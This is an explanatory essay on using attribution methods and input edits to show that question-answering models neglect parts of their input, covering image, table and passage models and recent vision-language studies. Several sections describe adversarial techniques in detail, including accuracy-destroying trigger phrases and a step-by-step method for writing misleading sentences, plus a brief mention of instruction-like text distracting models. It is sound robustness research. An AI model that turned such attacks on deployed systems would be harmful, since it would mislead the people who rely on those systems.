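Low attribution scores for nouns suggest that replacing the noun in a question should often leave the answer unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues picked ten nouns that consistently had low attributions, including "tweet", "childhood", "copyrights" and "jumper". They replaced the subject of the question with each noun in turn, so that "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" Averaged over the ten nouns, the model kept the same answer for 75.6 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

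This is the most direct evidence in the study that the model neglects the subject of the question, but the exact figure should be read with care. If a photograph shows one man riding a horse and the question is "What is the tweet doing?", a person might take "tweet" for a mistake and answer "riding" anyway. "How many tweet are there?" is a fairer test because the answer should be zero, but the overall figure combines both kinds of question. The researchers also chose the replacement nouns for their low scores. Nouns with higher scores might have changed more answers, and without that comparison the test is better evidence about the model than about the accuracy of IG.

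### Adding a harmless phrase

Conversely, adding words with high attributions should change the model's answers even if they don't change what the question means. To test this, Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three phrases containing such words and put them in front of every validation question. As controls, they used three phrases made of words that IG had scored as unimportant.

| Phrase added | Accuracy (%) | Drop from 61.1% (points) |
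|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 35.5 | 25.6 |
| in not many words | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| what is the answer to | 31.7 | 29.4 |
| All three combined | 19.0 | 42.1 |
| tell me (control) | 51.3 | 9.8 |
| answer this (control) | 55.7 | 5.4 |
| answer this for me (control) | 49.8 | 11.3 |
| All three controls combined | 46.9 | 14.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in accuracy from 61.1 to 19 per cent. The lower figure counts a question as failed if any one of the three phrases makes the model answer it wrongly. A real user would add one phrase at most, so the rows for single phrases are a better guide to performance in use. Each phrase on its own still roughly halves the model's accuracy.

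Part of the drop comes from adding any phrase at all. The control phrases, combined in the same way, lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, about a third of the 42.1-point drop from the other phrases. The controls are also shorter on average, which could make their effect smaller. In the fairest comparison, between the two four-word phrases, the model is 17.3 points less accurate with "in not many words" than with "answer this for me". So the attributions did help to find the damaging words, although the sample is small, with three handwritten phrases on each side.

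Consistent with this, the slides also show that deleting a list of words with little content, such as "is", "are", "there" and "doing", lowered the model's accuracy from 61.1 to 52.0 per cent. Mudrakarta and colleagues found similar faults in models for tables and passages of text.

### Questions from blind users

People rarely ask a computer nonsensical questions like the one about speaking bricks, but they do use phrases such as "answer this for me". Halbe (2020) tried the same approach in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, using VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people and the conversational questions they asked about them. Many of these questions have no answer because the photograph is unsuitable or doesn't show the object, and a model can respond "unanswerable".

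Halbe judged VizWiz too small to measure the importance of common words, so Halbe computed the attributions with a different model on a larger general dataset, VQA v2. Each word got a total and an average attribution. The average corrects for how often a word occurs, which the 2018 ranking did not do. "What", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently scored high among words without content. Halbe built phrases from these and other generic words and tested them on two models trained on VizWiz: Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, and Kazemi and Elqursh's model.

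Pythia's accuracy was 53 per cent on the original questions. It fell to 46.3 per cent with "answer this for me" in front and to 42.3 per cent with "in not many words". The longer prefix "in not many words what is the answer to" lowered it to 38.2 per cent, and Pythia then classified 97 per cent of the questions as unanswerable, up from 58 per cent. Phrases at the end of the question reduced Pythia's accuracy less but the other model's more, from 48.8 to 38.4 per cent in the worst case.

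These drops are smaller than those of 2018, partly because the models had less accuracy to lose. With empty questions, Pythia still scored 35.4 per cent and the other model 38.4 per cent. So many VizWiz questions are unanswerable that a model can score well by calling every question unanswerable. The follow-up is also weaker evidence that attributions identify the damaging words. "Answer this for me", one of the harmless controls in 2018, was only four points less damaging than "in not many words" in the follow-up, and Halbe had no separate set of controls.

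When Halbe changed a question's meaning by substituting low-attribution words, the models mostly switched to "unanswerable". Pythia also gave that response to over 90 per cent of questions about objects not in the photograph, such as "which country's flag is this?" Halbe takes this as a sign of robustness, and it is better than answering "very". But Pythia gives the same response to nearly every question that follows a polite preamble, so the response doesn't show that the model detected that the flag was missing. A needless "unanswerable" is safer for a blind user than a wrong answer, but no more useful.

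### Whether current models neglect the question

Current vision-language models connect an image-processing network to a large language model and write free-form answers. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they are much more sensitive to the wording of a question than the 2017 model was, though some kinds of word still cause errors. Their neglect of the image is now better documented than their neglect of the question.

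The closest counterpart to the noun-replacement test is in Qi and Wang's *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026). They generated pairs of yes/no questions about one photograph that differ in one detail and have opposite answers, such as whether it contains a white drape or a purple one. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that ignored the changed word would score zero. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, got 87.4 per cent of 747 pairs right.

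Some of that could come from clues in the wording, since a simple classifier that received only the text of the questions scored 67.3 per cent. But the vision-language model still scored 84.8 per cent on the 244 pairs where those clues point to the wrong answer. It did poorly on vertical position, scoring 42.9 per cent on pairs that swap "above" and "below", compared with 91.8 per cent on pairs that swap "left" and "right". A person had been able to answer both questions in every pair, so unclear photographs are unlikely to explain the errors.

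Qi and Wang then trained the model on its own failures, which produced a current example of wrong logic that validation data miss. Many of the supposed failures were errors in the stored labels. Training without filtering out these errors reduced accuracy from 88.0 to 4.0 per cent on pairs that involved a negated question about an absent object, such as whether there is no toaster in a picture without one. None of the development benchmarks revealed the damage, but it appeared in the human-labelled pairs and when the researchers replaced the images with black ones. Filtering the labels first raised the above/below score to 95.6 per cent, but accuracy on absent objects still fell to 65.9 per cent.

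Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (*Jako Tako or Fluent?*, 2026) repeated the empty-question test on larger models, using questions about Polish culture and language. They removed either the question or the image and kept everything else, including the answer options.

| Model | Multiple choice, full input (%) | Without question (%) | Without image (%) | Open answers, full input (%) | Without image (%) |
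|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 | 64.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 64.1 | 51.8 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 | 56.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 | 54.9 | 1.0 |

On multiple choice, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 87 per cent of its accuracy without the question, about twice the share that the 2017 model kept. The options reveal much about the question, so this doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 is twice as overstable. A person shown a photograph of a castle and four place names, for example, could guess what the question was. Random choice would score only 0.4 per cent, because a model has to be right under every rotation of the options, so the models must be matching options to the picture. On open questions, every model's accuracy without the question was zero, which is nearly inevitable when a model receives only an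 image. Neither format measures how much weight a model gives the question when it has one, so paired questions are the better test.

An overstable model can also have the opposite fault and change its answer when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, as the 2017 model did. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) added details that leave the right answer unchanged, and accuracy fell in most cases for the three models it tested. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers after a harmless rewording or a shift of the image by a few pixels.

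More recent papers have also tested whether models answer questions they should decline. *VisionTrap* (2025) paired surreal images with unanswerable questions and found that the model LLaVA answered 99 per cent of the time when it was given answer options. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave open models images that did not support the question. Without special training, the models answered as if the image did support it in 45 to 88 per cent of cases. Training cut this to between 3 and 18 per cent, but it also made the models refuse some answerable questions.

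### Whether current models neglect the image

Much of the concern about images comes from how well models score without them. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models given only the text scored 66.7 per cent on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images, on average over six benchmarks. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, its accuracy dropped in most categories, so the usual practice of using such prompts to screen for questions that models can answer without the image may miss many of them.

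Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions. On the remaining questions from a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with images, compared with 61.5 per cent on the full set. The filter exaggerates the contrast because it also removes easy questions and questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. The researchers say they do not claim that models never use images.

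Questions can be written so that answering them requires the picture. A model without images passed only four of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) on all three attempts. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), removing the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy on yes/no questions from 94 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance. Blacking out parts of the image lowered it to 88 or 78 per cent, depending on how much was covered.

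A more telling experiment keeps the question fixed and edits the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added an extra leg to pictures of birds and mammals and asked five models to count the legs. They were right 2.12 per cent of the time on average. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used image pairs of this kind with a small Qwen model. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images, and in 131 of those cases it gave the same number after the edit. Thin legs are hard to see, which may explain some of the errors. But a model that only had trouble counting would make varied mistakes, and this one nearly always returned the usual number. As in the 2018 result, the answer stayed the same when the input changed, but here the change was to the image instead of the question.

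When a question comes with several images, models often rely on just one. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that are meant to require more than one image, and found that 24.2 per cent can be answered from one image or from the question alone. On questions that do need several images, 75 to 85 per cent of the wrong answers from three open models matched an answer the same model had given from a single image, whereas about half would match by chance. The strongest proprietary model scored 68 per cent on the 400 hardest questions.

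The 2018 attributions could not have shown any of this, because the baseline kept the image and IG therefore gave it no score. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) divides the credit among the video, the question and the answer options for six video models. It uses Shapley values, which rely on the same averaging as the Shapley–Shubik method. In five of the six models, the video as a whole contributed less than its even share. Single frames also contributed less than single words, though neighbouring frames are often so alike that removing one should make little difference.

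IG can make the same split between text and image if the baseline removes both. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one, then adds up the absolute values of the scores for each. It uses only eight steps along the path, so a developer copying this set-up should use more and check that the split holds.

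## Questions about tables and passages: right answers by wrong steps

The 2017 image model outputs only an answer, so researchers have to infer its logic from attributions and edited questions. The second model Mudrakarta and colleagues examined answers questions about tables by composing a short program. Anyone can read the program to check whether it fits the question, and so can see when the model reached a right answer by wrong steps. The third model answers questions about passages of text and has no readable steps. For this model, they checked whether attributions predict which misleading sentences will fool it.

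### How Neural Programmer answers a question

The table model is Neural Programmer. Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, trained it on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions about 2,108 tables from Wikipedia. The model takes four steps for every question. At each step it picks one of 15 built-in operations and, if the operation needs one, a column. A record of which rows are currently selected carries the result from one step to the next. These are the operations that matter most here:

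- "reset" selects every row, and also fills a step when the question needs fewer than four.
- "max" and "min" keep the row with the highest or lowest value in a column.
- "first" and "last" keep only the top or bottom row of those selected.
- "prev" and "next" move the selection up or down by one row. If every row is selected, "prev" drops the last row and "next" drops the first.
- "count" returns the number of selected rows, and "print" returns their cells in a column.

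For example, when asked "which section is longest", the model resets twice, applies "max" to the kilometres column and prints the name. This program would give the right answer for any table with those columns.

The training data contain only questions, tables and final answers, so nothing in them distinguishes a sound program from one that selects the right cell by accident. Neelakantan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's correct answers come from programs that would fail on other tables. The model answered 34.2 per cent of the test questions correctly, close to the 37.1 per cent achieved by the best system of the time. Mudrakarta's team trained their own copy, which scored 33.5 per cent on the validation questions.

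### The most gold medals

One validation question is "which nation earned the most gold medals?" The model's program is "reset", "prev", "first" and "print (nation)". It selects all rows, drops the last, takes the top one and prints the nation. The answer is right because the table happens to list nations from most gold medals to fewest. If someone sorted the table alphabetically, the program would return the first nation alphabetically.

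The model assigns a probability to each choice of operation or column, so IG can explain each choice separately. The baseline keeps the same table but leaves the question empty and sets to zero the inputs that record which columns match words in the question. With the baseline, the model's third operation is "max" on the column of total medals, but with the real question it is "first".

| Input | Score for choosing "first" |
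|---|---|
| Column-match input | 1.96 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| the | −0.09 |
| Marker for a matched column name | −0.10 |
| which | −0.21 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| most | −0.62 |

The scores sum to 0.99, so by completeness the question raised the probability of "first" from almost 0 to almost 1. "Most" should lead to "max", and its negative score means it pushed the model away from "first", but "gold" and the column match outweighed it. Mudrakarta and colleagues call "gold" the trigger for the operation, but the column-match input has twice the score of "gold", and a display that showed only the words would have left it out.

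The empty question gave a program closer to the right one, because "max" on the gold column would have answered the question however the rows were ordered.

The attributions don't explain why the model chooses "prev", because it also makes that choice for the empty question and the researchers gave such choices a score of zero. The researchers explain the correct answer partly by noting that the winning nation is not in the last row. However, in a table with two or more rows, "first" returns the top row whether or not "prev" has dropped the last one, so the sorting alone explains the correct answer.

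### Programs chosen without a question

Given an empty question, Neural Programmer still outputs a program, which can depend only on the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues call this the table's default program. On average, 36.9 per cent of the operations chosen for real questions matched the default for the same table. They conclude that the model relies significantly on the table.

The percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline, because many matches would occur even if the model took full account of every question. The researchers list default programs for 320 tables. All of them begin with "reset" and 317 end with "print". Neelakantan and colleagues report that 69.3 per cent of the model's correct answers come from programs that use "print", which a program must use to copy an answer from a cell.

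The default programs are better evidence. For 68 of the tables, the default was "reset", "prev", "max", "print", and IG attributed these choices to column names such as "rank", "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "total". Some medal tables end with a row that adds up the medals of all nations, and "max" would pick that row if "prev" did not remove it first. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the model learned this sequence from training tables with such a row.

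The habit makes sense only for tables with a total row. The model chooses its operations from the column names rather than the cell contents, and the column names are the same whether or not a table has a total row. In a table without one, the model will therefore drop the last nation. This does no harm if the table is sorted and the question asks which nation won the most medals, since the last nation won't be the answer. But if the question asks which nation won the fewest, "prev" followed by "min" would leave out the nation most likely to be the answer. A validation set with few questions of that kind would hardly reveal the fault.

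A developer can find a default program just by running the model on an empty question. IG also shows why the model probably chose that program, so the developer knows what kind of table to test next.

### Deleting and adding words

Neural Programmer also bases operations on words with little content. For "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" leads it to choose "next", and deleting "at" makes the answer wrong. When the researchers deleted a handpicked list of such words from the validation questions, accuracy fell from 33.5 to 28.5 per cent. They tested only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so the result leaves out any wrong answers that the deletions might have corrected, which would have offset part of the loss. Still, people used to search engines do type things like "top ethnicity", and the model lost about one in seven of its correct answers on questions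 shortened in roughly this way.

For the opposite test, the team wrote phrases containing words that trigger operations without good reason. For instance, "not" triggers "next", "last" and "min". They put each phrase before or after the question and compared the results with those from two phrases made of low-attribution words.

| Phrase added | Accuracy, phrase after question (%) | Accuracy, phrase before question (%) |
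|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| in not many words | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| if its all the same | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| one way or another | 20.0 | 23.5 |
| do you know (control) | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| please answer (control) | 30.7 | 32.3 |

Accuracy was 3.3 per cent when a question counted as failed if any of the four trigger phrases led to a wrong answer, and 27.1 per cent when the same rule was applied to the two controls. Four phrases have more chances to cause a failure than two, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Taken singly, the trigger phrases still did clearly more harm than the controls. The least damaging trigger phrase lowered accuracy by 10 points when placed before the question, and the most damaging control lowered it by 4 points when placed after the question. The controls are again shorter, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, the evidence that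 attributions can identify harmful words is more convincing here than for the image model, where controls lowered accuracy by up to 11 points.

### What the altered tables test

To measure how far the model depends on row order, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran it on altered versions of the validation tables, and its accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 per cent. They describe this as a row-reordering attack, but the tables come from Pasupat and Liang's *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016), whose method goes beyond reordering rows in some ways and falls short of it in one.

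Pasupat and Liang's software fills each column of a table with cells drawn from that same column, keeping sorted columns sorted. A nation can therefore end up with another nation's medals, and the right answer usually changes. Crowd workers supplied the new answers.

Under this last rule, a gold column sorted from highest to lowest in the original stays sorted in every altered version, so the top row still has the most gold medals. A model that always takes the first row would keep getting the medal question right, except perhaps where redrawing the cells produced a tie at the top. The fall to 23 per cent therefore comes largely from other faults, along with some errors in the new labels. It is good evidence that many of the model's correct answers depended on accidental features of the original tables, but it probably understates how much the model relied on sorted ones. Reversing the rows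 and changing nothing else would test this reliance directly.

### Filtering out accidental programs

Pasupat and Liang originally built the altered tables to clean training data. Some table models learn from example programs, and a common way to get these is to search for every program that returns the right answer. On average, the search returned about 25,000 programs per question in WikiTableQuestions, and only about 3,000 of them computed what the question asked. Returning the right answer on one table is therefore very weak evidence that a program's logic is correct.

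One of their examples is a table of an athlete's races, with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the latest first place and prints the venue. An accidental one takes the first-place finish with the longest time, which also happens to be in Thailand because that race was a relay. In an altered table the correct program returns China and the accidental one returns Germany, so a person's answer for that table exposes the second program. The filter works like this:

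1. Generate 30 altered versions of the table.
2. Run every candidate program on all of them, and group the programs that agree on every version.
3. Choose the five versions whose answers would best separate the groups.
4. Ask crowd workers to answer the question for those five tables.
5. Discard every program that disagrees with the workers.

The researchers checked the filter on 177 questions for which they had written correct programs by hand. It wrongly discarded the correct programs in 9 per cent of cases, and in 11.3 per cent it left no programs, partly because workers made mistakes or read the question differently. For the remaining questions, it removed 92.1 per cent of the accidental programs.

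Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *It was the training data pruning too!*, found by chance how much this filter contributes to accuracy. They were studying a newer table model by Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner, then the best on WikiTableQuestions. They expected it to have learned accidental programs from its training data, but most of its programs were sound. They then learned that the downloadable training programs had already been through Pasupat and Liang's filter, which the model's designers may not have noticed. When Mudrakarta and colleagues retrained the model on unfiltered programs, its accuracy dropped from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent.

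Filtering improved results on ordinary evaluation data, but in SpurBreast the models with the worst logic had the best validation scores. This is probably because magnetic field strength predicted the label in every SpurBreast scan, while a program that works by accident on one table rarely works on the next, so learning from it mostly adds noise. "Take the first row" is an exception because so many tables are sorted. The filtering paper uses this program as its example of what the filter removes, but the filter may often miss it because sorted columns stay sorted.

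The result covers one model, whose settings the team did not retune for the unfiltered data. They also proposed adding altered tables and their new answers to the training data of models such as Neural Programmer, but did not test this.

### Sentences that mislead a passage model

For questions about passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied a model by Yu and colleagues that answers by copying a stretch of text from the passage. Its F1 score of 84.6 was the best at the time on SQuAD, a dataset of about 107,700 questions on Wikipedia passages. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

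They built on an attack from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, which adds a sentence to the end of the passage. The sentence resembles an answer to the question but answers a different one, so the right answer stays the same. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The attack has four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
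2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

The full attack tries up to five approved sentences and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. It lowered the average F1 of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, largely because anyone given five versions of a question is more likely to get one wrong. With one sentence picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models' average fell to 46.6. Jia and Liang call this fault overstability, because the models treat a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution as if it were about ABC's domestic distribution.

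IG offers an explanation of why some of these sentences fool the model and others don't. A sentence that changes a word from the question should still look like an answer to the model if the model gives that word little weight, but not if it gives the word a lot. In a question about Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low attribution, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the model. In a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, "Australia" had a high attribution, and a sentence about New Zealand didn't fool it.

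Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 pairs of questions and added sentences. The model answered all the questions correctly without the added sentence, but got 508 wrong with it. These attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the sentence kept every noun and adjective with a high attribution, and 37 per cent of the time when it left one out. Keeping the important words therefore made an attack 62 per cent more likely to succeed. The paper's introduction says "50% more likely", which is too low for these 1,000 cases, but it mentions only nouns and so may rest on a slightly different count.

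The rule is only modestly useful for predicting whether a single attack will succeed. The percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600 cases. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would be right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for always predicting success.

A simpler explanation is that a sentence that keeps the important words has often had fewer words replaced overall, so it resembles the question more closely. That alone could make it more misleading, whatever the attributions. The study doesn't test this by comparing sentences that keep one high-attribution word with sentences that keep one low-attribution word instead. It does include five failed attacks that worked after the researchers restored words with high attributions. In three of these, they also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, so the attacks may have worked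 because of the move rather than the restored words.

Results from another attribution method, LIME, give some support to the broader finding that passage models ignore much of the question. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) applied it to 800 questions that another SQuAD model answered correctly, then deleted the words one at a time, starting with those LIME scored lowest. In some cases the answer stayed right with over 90 per cent of the question gone. "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" still got "sedimentary" when only "type" remained. Basaj and colleagues partly blame the dataset, because each passage is short and usually mentions only one "type" of anything. They also counted an answer as right if it shared a single word with the correct one, which makes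 the model seem to ignore more of the question than it does.

### Reordered tables and current models

The 2018 scores come from models that nobody would choose today. Current language models answer most WikiTableQuestions questions correctly, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they rely much less on shortcuts based on row order, although a table's layout can still change their answers.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *The Power of Order*. They removed questions that depend on row order, such as those about the first entry, and rearranged the tables without changing any row's contents. Gemini 2.5, one of the two models in the table below, graded each answer, including its own, from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one.

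| Table layout | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Rows reversed | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Columns reversed | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Rows and columns shuffled | 0.78 | 0.68 |

A model that answered "which nation earned the most" by taking the top row would fail when the row order was reversed. GPT-4o lost only 4 points, so it can't have been using that shortcut often. Both models lost more when the columns were reordered. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the model receives the table as one long line of text, in which moving a column alters every row. They found questions to exclude by searching for words such as "first", "last" and "top". A few questions about what comes "next" in a table may have slipped through, which would exaggerate the drops.

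For open models, they also used gradients to search for the most harmful arrangement. The score of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.33 with a random shuffle, to 0.30 with the worst of 20 random shuffles, and to 0.26 with the gradient search. Using gradients therefore lowered the score only a little more than repeated shuffling did.

Xing, He and colleagues (2025) also found, in *MMTU*, that shuffling rows lowered the scores of GPT-5 and three other models on 25 kinds of table task. Shuffling columns lowered the scores further, even though the researchers left the three leftmost columns in place.

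Models that can run code seem less sensitive to layout. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models Python and other tools and changed the files in ways that should not affect the answer. After a change, Claude Sonnet 5 failed an average of 9.1 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-5.5 failed 13.2 per cent. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Shuffling rows or columns was among the least harmful changes, which makes sense because code that finds the maximum of a column works for any order of rows.

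Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations harmed all eight models more than any other change. Neural Programmer had a similar problem with total rows, since it also had to distinguish data rows from other rows. It solved this with a fixed rule, while the current models often failed to exclude the extra rows despite the labels.

Shi and colleagues also made questions unanswerable, either by removing necessary data or by adding contradictory values. A model scored a full point for declining with a valid reason and half a point for noting the problem but answering anyway. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.2 per cent. For contradictory data, the average over all models was 0.46 per cent. The models usually found some calculation that would run and reported its result. In these cases, even a readable program may not show the fault unless the reader also checks the data it runs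 on.

### Distracting text and current models

Misleading text still lowers accuracy in models that answer from retrieved documents. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a set that contained the information needed to answer medical exam questions. Accuracy fell from 35.1 to 22.8 per cent when the changed document conflicted with the others, and to 24.6 per cent when it was written to mislead. This is close to Jia and Liang's attack, except that a conflicting document contradicts the right answer, which their added sentence never does. A careful reader might also hesitate over which document to believe.

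*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that when reference material contained text that looked like an instruction, larger models were more easily distracted from the user's request than smaller ones. These models give the stray text too much weight, which is oversensitivity rather than overstability. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step are also easily misled by distractors, and introduces a training set of questions mixed with irrelevant documents and conversations to make them more robust.

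Merely irrelevant text has little effect on average scores, but it can change accuracy on single questions considerably. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on each benchmark changed by no more than 0.9 points, because gains on some questions nearly cancelled out losses on others. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where accuracy fell most, the drop was 10 points for GPT-5.5, 26 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for chance variation. The researchers ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the effect without removing it.

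These effects are small compared with those of the phrases that cut Neural Programmer's accuracy by more than half. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so a developer could find them only by testing the model they use.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) offers a recent parallel to models neglecting a word in the question. The study altered one fact in each of a set of multiple-choice questions about current news, such as who did something or when, to test whether models would notice. On the original questions, four leading models scored between 88 and 96 per cent. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent and GPT-5 scored 19 per cent, where guessing among the six options would give about 17. GPT-5 may have noticed the wrong detail and treated it as a slip by the user, as a person might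 with "What is the tweet doing?" The scores can't distinguish this from overlooking the word, but in both cases the answer doesn't correct the user's mistake.

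## Confirming a suspicion by changing the input

An attribution can suggest that a model relies on a spurious cue or neglects a feature that should matter. A perturbation test checks this by changing chosen parts of an input and observing whether the prediction changes as it should. Researchers often leave this step out. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed papers that used attributions to explain how neural networks play video games. Only three of the 46 claims it found in 11 papers came with further experimental evidence.

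### Designing the test

No experiment could have refuted some of these claims, such as one that a network "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim state which feature has high scores, what specific thing the model has therefore learned, and how it will therefore behave. The same form works for a suspicion that the model ignores part of its input. In the question about bricks, "symmetrical" had a low score, which suggests that the model ignores the adjective, so it should still answer "very" when "asymmetrical" replaces it.

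A test can then go as follows:

1. Before running the model, write down the change to make and the failure you expect.
2. Write edits that have a clear right answer. For a suspected spurious cue, change the cue and keep the right answer the same. For suspected neglect, change the feature so that the right answer changes too.
3. Write control edits of the same kind and size. For a suspected cue, these change features with low scores. For suspected neglect, the feature in question already has a low score, so the controls change features with high scores.
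4. Apply both sets of edits to inputs the model answers correctly, leaving out those that first raised the suspicion.
5. Compare how often the model fails on each set.

Each edit should change the suspected feature and as little else as possible. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters something else that matters. Turning "What is the man doing?" into "What is the tweet doing?" has this problem because it changes the subject but also makes the question nonsense. If a photograph shows a man riding and a woman reading, "What is the woman doing?" is a better edit because it is an ordinary question that a model will get wrong if it ignores the noun.

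The test also needs enough inputs to separate a real difference from chance. Suppose the model fails on a share $p_1$ of $n$ inputs with the main edit, and on a share $p_2$ of $n$ other inputs with the control edit. The standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With failure rates of 30 and 20 per cent for the two edits, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points for 100 inputs per edit and 3 points for 400. The 10-point difference could be chance in the smaller test but is very unlikely to be in the larger one. Making both edits to the same inputs usually gives a more precise comparison.

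### What each result supports

For a suspected spurious cue, there are four broad outcomes.

| Failures after changing the cue | Failures after control edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | The model relies on the cue for these inputs |
| Many | Many | Almost any edit upsets the model, so the test says little about the cue |
| Few | Few | The model can answer these inputs without the cue |
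| Few | Many | The attributions ranked the features wrongly, or the controls changed something important |

If the model rarely fails after one kind of edit, the prediction was wrong, but the cue may still be a problem. In the skin-cancer example, removing the ruler from a photograph of a cancer makes the "both" model fail but not the "either" model, while adding a ruler to a photograph of healthy skin makes only the "either" model fail. A developer should therefore try both edits before dropping the suspicion.

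Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A trained network's attributions were high around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that it had learned to aim at such gaps. If so, the high attributions should follow the gap when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the attributions around the gap grew weaker for shifts in one direction and stronger for shifts in the other, so they depended on where the gap was. This removes the evidence for the claim but doesn't quite refute it, since the researchers measured the attributions and not where the network aimed.

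In another game, Amidar, the displayed score was often as prominent in the attributions as the player's character. When the researchers altered the displayed number, the network scored fewer points, by amounts that depended on the alteration, but the attributions looked much the same. They correctly showed that the number mattered, but not which alterations would hurt performance. These experiments did not use IG.

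### When the edited input is strange

An edited input may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's response may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs. This can make a model look too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues used input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). This procedure repeatedly deletes the least important word, judged by the gradient at the input, as long as the prediction stays the same. They applied it to three models, including Kazemi and Elqursh's, which answers questions about images. These questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow" with almost the same confidence. People's accuracy fell from 76 per cent on the full questions to 41 per cent on the shortened ones.

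A model may still use some of the deleted words even if its prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues attribute the unchanged prediction to overconfidence, because models are never trained to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain on shortened inputs, reduction stopped earlier, at 5.0 words instead of 2.3 for questions about passages, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The importance of the remaining words also shifted with each deletion. In one question, "advertisement" went from most to least important in a single step.

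The effect of deleting a single word is easier to interpret. One passage gives the places where two football teams practised, and the question is about the Broncos. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Because the rest of the question was intact, this is good evidence that the model made little use of that word.

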